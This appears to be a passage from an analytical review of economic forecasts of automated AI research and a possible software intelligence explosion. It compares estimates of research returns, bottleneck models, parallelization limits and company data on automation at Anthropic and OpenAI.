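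These figures come from the preprint of the study, which *Research Policy* published in 2024. Research Professional News (2024) reported that AI could massively increase the efficiency of research. That result depends on research in general becoming as capital-intensive as research in vision, a condition that a short summary like this easily leaves out.

### How Forethought adjusted the vision estimate

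In Forethought's analysis of March 2025, Eth and Davidson also based their range of 1 to 4 for AI research mainly on vision, where r is about 1.4. They also used the estimates for chess, reinforcement learning and the two kinds of solver, which they considered less relevant, and made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. A survey of many families of algorithms found a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4.

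Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely much on this last number. The survey also gives reason for caution, since close to half of the families had barely improved. The median therefore lies near the boundary between almost no progress and substantial progress, and a slightly different selection of algorithms could have given an r near zero.

They then argued that the vision estimate of 1.4 is too low because it leaves out two kinds of progress. Improvements made after a model's initial training multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New capabilities might double it again. Applying both factors in full would give 5.6, so the range of 1 to 4 is a judgement. They halved it to allow for fixed hardware.

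*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) breaks this judgement into steps. Its r includes the discount for fixed compute, so it is comparable to the discounted figures from Ho and Whitfill, not the original ones.

| Step | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
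| Improvements after initial training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No larger hardware to design new methods for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling at the start converts better models into an equivalent number of extra copies. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model as though it had twice the computation. Davidson and Houlden asked how many doublings in the number of copies of the old model would help research as much as this better model does. Small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, although they put more weight on the experiments. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a final r of 1.0.

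The factor of 1.45 covers techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools. Davidson and Houlden did not set it higher because they suspect that the gains from such techniques soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

They reduced r by only a quarter to account for compute no longer growing, because they think the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and companies can't run more of those than they used to. But their own simulation weights researchers and compute equally. In that model, if compute had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed would halve r, which would make the final value about 0.8.

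The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the computation vision models need halves every nine months, while OpenAI estimates that it halves every 16 months. OpenAI measured only one modest level of accuracy, so its estimate leaves out methods that help only on larger hardware. But the two estimates also differ for reasons unrelated to hardware, so the ratio may overstate the effect of hardware.

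For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become about ten billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. Each tenfold improvement therefore lowers r by 0.17, and they expect about three by 2030.

Together, the upward adjustments multiply the vision estimate by 2.9 and the downward ones by 0.3. These nearly cancel, so the adjusted estimate of 1.2 is close to the vision estimate of 1.4 only by coincidence and doesn't confirm it.

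Davidson and Houlden checked the result by considering only the efficiency of running models, which doesn't require converting capabilities into copies. They got an r of 1 to 2 and called this broadly consistent with 1.2. But the check leaves out all three downward adjustments, which would reduce the range to 0.3 to 0.6.

They represented their uncertainty with a range from a third of the central value of 1.2 to three times it (0.4 to 3.6), and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives r a 58% chance of being above one. With a central value of 0.8, the same method would give 40%.

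### What the simulation yields

The simulation starts when AI systems can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Estimates from surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model had mostly been between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable AI systems may have found the easy improvements by then.

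From that point, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent p is λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research, and has a median of 0.3. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

The distance to that limit is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first such AI system takes about 10^28 operations. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^24 during 30 years of learning, which suggests that AI training could become at least 10,000 times as efficient. They also allow for AI learning more efficiently than people do, for example from better data. In total, they estimate that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten.

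They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. A year of progress here means the progress made in a recent year, when hardware and software contributed equally, so three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvements. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model barely changed the results. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before it takes over the research completely, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but that version also used a higher r.

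The forecast of three years' progress in one year depends mainly on the initial eightfold jump, and less on r. With all inputs at their medians, the formulas give about 26 doublings in the first year, equivalent to a little over three years of progress. At its fastest, the pace is only about 16% higher than immediately after the jump. If r were one throughout, so that progress never accelerated, there would be 32 doublings, or four years' worth. Starting r at the chess value of 0.82 still gives about 16 doublings, or two years' worth. Ten years' progress in one year would also require a high r and very distant limits.

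### A tenfold pace in 17 months, or a slower one in 52

Chan and colleagues made none of these adjustments. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.

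For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the nine together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They say this requires r to stay at this level and no other bottleneck to appear.

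The same calculation with the chess estimates uses a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476. The difference is now −0.084, so each doubling takes 2^0.084, or about 1.06, times as long as the last:

4.5 × (1.06^9 − 1)/(1.06 − 1) ≈ 52 months

By the end, the pace has fallen to about 60% of what it was at the start.

Neither choice of fields is clearly right. The chess data are better, but they describe only one program, and r could be above one in chess too. The estimates for the three AI fields are closer to the subject of the forecast but less precise. For reinforcement learning, the 90% range for r is 0.38 to 2.71. Averaging the central values hides this uncertainty, and the 17-month figure has no margin of error.

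The high λ matters as well as the high r, and Ho and Whitfill themselves consider that λ unrealistic. The next table keeps r at 1.39 and changes only λ.

| λ | β | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (average of three AI fields) | 1.01 | 9 | 500-fold | 17 |
| 1.00 (the usual cap) | 0.72 | 12 | 4,000-fold | 23 |
| 0.60 (Davidson and Houlden's assumption) | 0.43 | 20 | 1 million-fold | 37 |
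| 0.39 (chess) | 0.28 | 31 | 2 billion-fold | 56 |

With the λ from chess, progress takes more than three times as long to become ten times as fast, even though r hasn't changed. Reaching that pace also requires r to stay at 1.39 while software becomes two billion times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall well before that. In their simulation with median inputs, r drops below one after about eight doublings. So if λ is low, progress may never become ten times as fast through this feedback alone.

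### From thousands of researchers to millions

Forecasts about automated research also apply these estimates to far more research than any field has had. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If AI reached expert level and needed as much computing to run as it does today, it could use that capacity to do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

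If the research workforce suddenly became 1,000 times as large, progress would become 1,000^λ times as fast, according to the Jones law. With the chess λ, progress would be 15 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take 4.5 months would take nine days. It would take a little over three hours with a λ of one, and 12 minutes with a λ of 1.40, which is hard to believe when a single training run can last three months. Chan and colleagues' calculation doesn't produce such a figure because it leaves out the initial jump in workforce, but the same exponents imply it.

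The historical record can't show which of these answers is closest. Stockfish's tests grew by 23% a year, and even in vision, the most extreme case, the number of authors took ten years to grow 600-fold. A λ that fits this data may not hold when the workforce grows a thousandfold at once.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard equation must eventually fail because it allows arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at once. A second factory can double the output of robots by repeating the first one's work, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing because its findings are already known. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

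At any given time, existing tools limit how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Even a very large team of engineers can't double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. Trammell calls the means of dividing and coordinating research "parallelization technology". One example is software that lets teams of AI agents work on a project together. Effective research is then the smaller of the amount available and the amount this technology can put to use.

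The pace of progress after automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual condition, r above one, still applies. If it improves more slowly than that number grows but faster than the technological frontier, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising.

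A simplified version of the model shows what this requires. Suppose that the usable amount of research rises in proportion to A^q. Once this ceiling is lower than the amount available, A^q replaces A as the research input, and progress accelerates only if

qr > 1

At Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39, q has to be above 0.72. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He thinks a shortage of research effort has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating that effort. If so, historical data would contain little sign of the ceiling.

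Historical estimates of r are therefore more useful for ruling out an explosion than for predicting one. In both Trammell's model and the usual one, progress on fixed inputs doesn't keep accelerating if r is below one. If r is above one, a forecaster still needs to know q.

He gives two reasons why AI research can't expand without limit. First, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and choose between promising directions.

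AI researchers may coordinate much better than human researchers. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell agrees that this could greatly raise the number of researchers who can work together usefully, but he expects a one-time increase to a new, higher limit.

His argument shows convincingly that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is low enough to affect these forecasts. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, nine doublings multiply the amount of research by about 500. If AI companies could make good use of more than 500 times their starting workforce, reaching a tenfold pace would still take 17 months. If they could use only 20 times their starting workforce, the ceiling would begin to slow progress after the fourth doubling, unless better coordination raised it in time.

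Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT more efficient to train. They would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, then test how much that size rises with better coordination tools. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas running out, which researchers can't do from growth rates alone.

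### More researchers or better ones

Because r doesn't distinguish between a larger workforce and a more able one, the forecasters have to choose how to convert between them. Chan and colleagues assume that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to one doubling of the number of researchers, while Davidson and Houlden assume that it is equivalent to two, and this difference alone doubles r.

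Critics of the forecasts can object that millions of mediocre researchers might not match one exceptional researcher. Chan and colleagues take the same possibility as a reason to think r is too low. They are right if software progress mainly produces better models, but the critics are right if it mainly makes the same models cheaper to run, because the company then just gets more of the researchers it already has.

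Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the hundred would have shared the same biases. He thinks today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and that this severely limits them. He expects developers to overcome the problem eventually, since they can alter a neural network far more than anyone can alter a brain. They can also improve each system's judgement about which research to pursue, and they don't have to worry about the systems leaving to found a competitor.

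In the economic model that Davidson and Houlden used as one guide to the initial jump, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). Speed helps more because faster researchers don't get in one another's way as additional ones do. Estimates of λ based on the number of people in a field are therefore a poor guide to the value of speed, although even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

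The average quality of human researchers may have changed as these fields grew. If the average author in computer vision contributed half as much in 2022 as in 2012 because so many newcomers had joined, effective research would have grown 300-fold instead of 600-fold, and the naive r would rise from about 1.45 to 1.6. Adding identical copies of an AI system wouldn't lower the average in this way, but it also wouldn't bring the new perspectives that newcomers do.

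Of the three forecasts, only the one by Besiroglu and colleagues uses a direct measure of researchers' quality. Their measure combines the size of a team with its members' records, so it can't show whether one excellent researcher contributes as much as ten ordinary ones. It also predicts citations, which are an imperfect guide to how much someone would improve an algorithm.

An exchange rate between quality and numbers becomes harder to interpret as the gains get larger. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective training compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, which by their exchange rate are worth 40 doublings of the number of copies. The extra copies and speed account for only about 12 of those. Greater ability would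 have to account for the other 28, so each AI researcher would have to be worth more than 100 million of its predecessors. If no number of predecessors could do the same work, even that figure is too low, and the number of equivalent researchers is no longer a useful measure.

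## Forecasts that let fields and tasks differ

A single r is a fair summary of research if AI speeds up every part of it equally. At the leading AI companies, AI now writes most of the code, while people still direct it and step in when it gets stuck. When each part of the work depends on the others, the slow parts limit overall progress, so an average of the speed-ups overstates the gain. Several recent models therefore give fields or tasks separate rates of progress.

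### How one slow task limits the rest

Suppose that research consists of two tasks, writing code and interpreting results. AI makes coding 100 times as productive but doesn't help with interpretation. The average of the two speed-ups is about 50, but the effect on research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. If σ is 0.5, research output is the harmonic mean of what the two tasks produce:

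R = 2/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

Both tasks start at 1, so R is 1. Raising x₁ to 100 raises R to 2/1.01, or 1.98. Even if coding took no time, R could not exceed 2.

A sensible laboratory would respond by moving people from coding to interpretation. The best split puts 91% of the effort into interpretation. This raises interpretation output by 82%, while coding still produces 18 times as much as before. R is then 3.3, and the ceiling rises to 4.

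The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives the general result for a laboratory that divides a fixed budget as well as possible. (The law of motion comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.) Suppose that AI performs a share a of the tasks, at first for the same cost as people, and then becomes m times as productive at them. Written in terms of σ, his formula implies that progress speeds up by a factor of

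[a·m^(σ−1) + 1 − a]^(−1/(1−σ))

The table applies this to a hundredfold improvement.

| Share of tasks that AI performs | Speed-up if σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 28 | 49 |
| 99% | 50 | 84 | 93 |

AI usually speeds up research more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does. With σ at 0.5, AI that was infinitely good at half the tasks would speed up research only fourfold, whereas AI 100 times as good as people at 90% of them would speed it up 28-fold.

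The share of tasks AI can do, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks all vary between fields. An economist who wants to use confidential census data has to wait for official approval. Someone designing a cancer drug may need a protein's structure, which AlphaFold can now predict, but also has to test the drug in cells, animals and people. The same AI system could therefore speed up software research far more than drug research, even if β and λ were the same in both.

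Benjamin Jones also shows how to estimate the gain from slightly better AI without listing the tasks or knowing σ. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.2%. In the two-task example, AI's share of spending starts at 50% and falls to 9% after the hundredfold improvement, so doubling its coding ability again would speed up research by less than 6%. This method depends on the laboratory spending its money well, and it leaves out the additional gain from machines taking over tasks they don't already perform.

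Economic history offers some support for this picture. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines in the United States grew at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and all general improvements combined. The economy grew much more slowly than its machines improved, as one would expect if people still had to do essential tasks. They describe their numbers as very preliminary.

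### Fields that speed one another up

Several fields can accelerate together even if none could accelerate alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study an innovation network, in which progress in each field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers run more experiments.

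Cunningham and colleagues use a matrix to express the condition for acceleration. Each entry m_ij is the percentage by which the pace of progress in field i (dA/dt in the Jones law) rises when the technology of field j improves by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above one. With only one field, the matrix has a single entry, which is 1 + λ − β under full automation, so the condition is again r > 1.

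The following numbers are invented to show what changes with two fields.

| | Software improves by 1% | Hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress rises by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Pace of hardware progress rises by | 0.3% | 0.7% |

On its own, software would slow down. Its pace rises by only 0.8% for each 1% gain, so its growth rate falls. Hardware would slow down too. If β is 1 in both fields, their values of r are 0.8 and 0.7, and a forecaster who checked each one against the threshold would rule out acceleration. But the largest eigenvalue is 1.05, so the two fields accelerate together. When both fields fall short alone, the condition is

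m₁₂m₂₁ > (1 − m₁₁)(1 − m₂₂)

Here the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.06. The left side would be zero if better software did nothing for hardware research, even if better hardware helped software a great deal. Using ideas from computer vision in language models therefore creates a feedback loop only if better language models also speed up vision research.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can mean the whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. The loop looks weak so far for the whole economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment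 over the past three years. The leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which helps them buy chips, but investors still provide much of the money.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. This is consistent with the estimates of returns that fall below one when Ho and Whitfill allow for fixed compute, because the simulation also includes progress outside software. The feedback loops through hardware and the economy are slower than the software loop, since companies have to build factories and data centres. The simulation also depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Tadepalli notes that its 110% annual growth rate for software researchers comes from fitting the model to other data, not from counting researchers.

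Davidson and colleagues find that hard tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow research.

### Two returns that must both exceed one

Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is spreading fast enough. The model holds hardware and human staff fixed and divides AI research into many tasks, with σ below one. AI progress can raise efficiency, the work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. It can also raise capability, the share of tasks it can perform.

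If only efficiency improves, AI work becomes abundant but people still have to do the remaining tasks. With L researchers and an automated share α, research output can't exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

When α and σ are both 0.5, the ceiling is four times what the researchers would produce alone, as in the two-task example. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI work over more tasks, so total output still can't exceed the combined work of the people and the AI systems. Sustained acceleration therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two eventually determines the pace.

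Each has its own return. The efficiency return is r, applied mainly to the cost of running AI, with a central estimate of 1.07.

The capability return is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. Under the assumption that longer tasks are harder to automate,

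r_C = k·s·g_h/((1 − σ)g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of staff, 0.86 log points a year. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so its growth rate, g_h, is 1.93 log points a year. Software accounts for a share s of that growth, 0.46, and larger training runs account for the rest. The exponent k converts longer horizons into automated work. At a k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the working hours still left to people. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is about 3.45.

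To include the uncertainty in these inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges that span the published evidence.

| Return | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns exceed one in 49% of the draws, only capability does in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Testing a single return is too lenient, because the capability return exceeds one in 86% of the draws and the efficiency return in 56%, compared with 49% for both together.

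Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. But that finding depends on the high capability return, which is weakly supported. The central value of k comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. There is also no direct estimate of σ for these tasks. If σ were zero, the central capability return would be about 1.35,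 or 0.54 with the lower k. The median capability return across the draws is well below 3.45 because the central values of k and σ are towards the top of their ranges.

The calculation may also count the same advance twice, once for making a new model more capable and once for making an old one cheaper to run. In the historical data, both trends continued while the amount of hardware grew. A company with fixed hardware might have to accept slower progress on one to get faster progress on the other, but the calculation draws the two rates independently.

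The largest omission is compute for experiments. Counting its past growth as research input lowers the efficiency return to 0.80 and would lower the capability return to about 2.6. Neither figure accounts for the effect of experimental compute no longer growing.

In the model, people also keep some share of the work at every level of technology, so it can't describe fully automated research. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as just a more efficient way to make ordinary choices. Within each task, it still treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent one.

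### Uneven progress across research tasks

A single growth rate for the time horizon can hide large differences between kinds of work. METR's tasks cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning. They have a clear scope, need little outside context, and are scored automatically. METR also rates them on 16 features that make work messy, and according to Tadepalli, the average task has about three and none has more than eight. Projects without a clear goal or a quick test of success could have much shorter horizons, and those horizons could be growing more slowly.

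Company tests find large gaps between kinds of research task. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, such as making a program run faster. The same models solved few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that the newer GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

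Judgement may be easier to automate than this contrast implies. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is a reason not to assume that people will always decide what to try next, though the lead is modest and on individual decisions, and it doesn't show that AI can choose a productive direction for a year's work.

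Fields also differ in their supply of training data. In mathematics and programming, a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on real experiments, which are slower and more expensive. Much of AI research resembles programming in this respect, so returns could be higher there than in the sciences where people hope to apply its results.

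Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at making models cheaper to train while making ordinary progress elsewhere. Narrow progress might spread later, for instance if an AI system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

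Even progress in algorithms may come in spurts. Suppose that training a model requires two processes and that AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the processes and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes each use half the resources at first, eliminating one's resource use only doubles overall efficiency. Natural limits can also cap gains, since a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. A forecaster who measured r during one of these short-lived gains would get a value too high for the period after it.

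Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as reducing the cost of running a model, and less with inventing new model designs. That would raise the efficiency return, which Tadepalli finds most likely to fall short. But it could exhaust the easy savings quickly, so a year or two of fast efficiency growth would be poor evidence that the return would stay above one.

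### Measuring research inside AI companies

A model by Cunningham and colleagues, first circulated in July 2026 and revised in September, shows how company data could replace part of a borrowed estimate. Besides r, the model requires the effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities and the effect of those capabilities on research effort. AI companies can observe much of this directly.

They set r at one because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Multiplying training efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the index. Acceleration therefore requires each extra point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching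 to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The best available comparison suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI brought no benefit at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, partly because such surveys cover people's tasks and leave out other inputs to research.

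But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

The comparison also depends on r. The required gain is 1/(6.5r), which is 31% if r is 0.5 but about 7% if r is 2.1, the naive value implied by a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At the higher r, the 9% from the survey would be enough. Settling the question requires measuring both how much AI helps researchers and how fast the resulting research improves the software.

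A second way to estimate the gain uses spending, in line with Benjamin Jones's rule. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by γ, which measures how much an extra point of capability is worth compared with running more copies. Older data imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. Even at the top of that range, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI researchers to reach 15% per point, and at the bottom no share would be enough.

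Spending on coding agents is rising quickly from a low level. In September 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on them, which Willison (2026) reproduces. It was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs $1 million a year and uses $2 million of experimental compute. Agents would then account for about 5% of the total, and the gain per point would be at most 1.4%.

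That is too far below the survey's 9% to average the two results. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the old values of γ may be too low for current agents. The spending method also leaves out the gain from AI taking over a task for the first time, which may be most of the benefit at this stage.

OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but without the exact starting value nobody can tell whether it is now large or still small. The size of the share also affects r. If running agents had averaged 5% of research spending during those months, growth that fast would have added almost 0.5 log points a year to research input. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they didn't know the share and their estimate of efficiency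 growth dates from before the rise of coding agents.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing the share of tasks that AI performs. Its earlier report, *When AI builds itself*, said that the company was delegating more and more of its development work to AI but had not reached full self-improvement. Daily lines of code added per engineer had risen about eightfold since 2024, although added code is a poor measure of added research. For its September report, Anthropic divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one.

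By that measure, the share of work that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99% in March to 74% in August, a rate of 0.70 log points a year. Tadepalli's time-horizon method implies a rate of 2.5. Using the lower rate in the formula, and again crediting 46% of it to software, reduces the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.96.

This rough calculation covers only five months, and Anthropic's standard is strict, because AI may be able to do tasks that people still supervise closely. The share may also rise faster once the company trusts its agents with longer projects. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt that capability is well above its threshold. Tadepalli couldn't use Anthropic's ratings because the company published only totals.

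Most of the other quantities needed for a direct estimate are also missing or incomplete.

| Quantity | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Outside estimates, mostly for older models | Training compute of recent models, including reinforcement learning |
| Compute for running AI researchers | OpenAI's 100-fold rise | Its share of research compute and its cost |
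| Division of research spending | Scattered estimates for a few companies | A yearly split between staff, experiments and AI researchers |
| Research staff | Estimates of total headcount | Researchers and engineers counted separately, by seniority |
| Tasks that AI performs | Anthropic's totals | The list of tasks and the rating for each |
| Value of a more capable model | Staff surveys | Trials that compare successive models on real research |
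| AI's own contributions | Individual examples | The share of technical advances that AI produced |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider some of these figures relatively easy for companies to track: headcount, the distribution of compute and the division of spending. They suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry. They also note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and barely measure the ability to generate ideas or choose between them.

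Randomized trials of how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using AI agents in place of human researchers. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would be about AI research itself.
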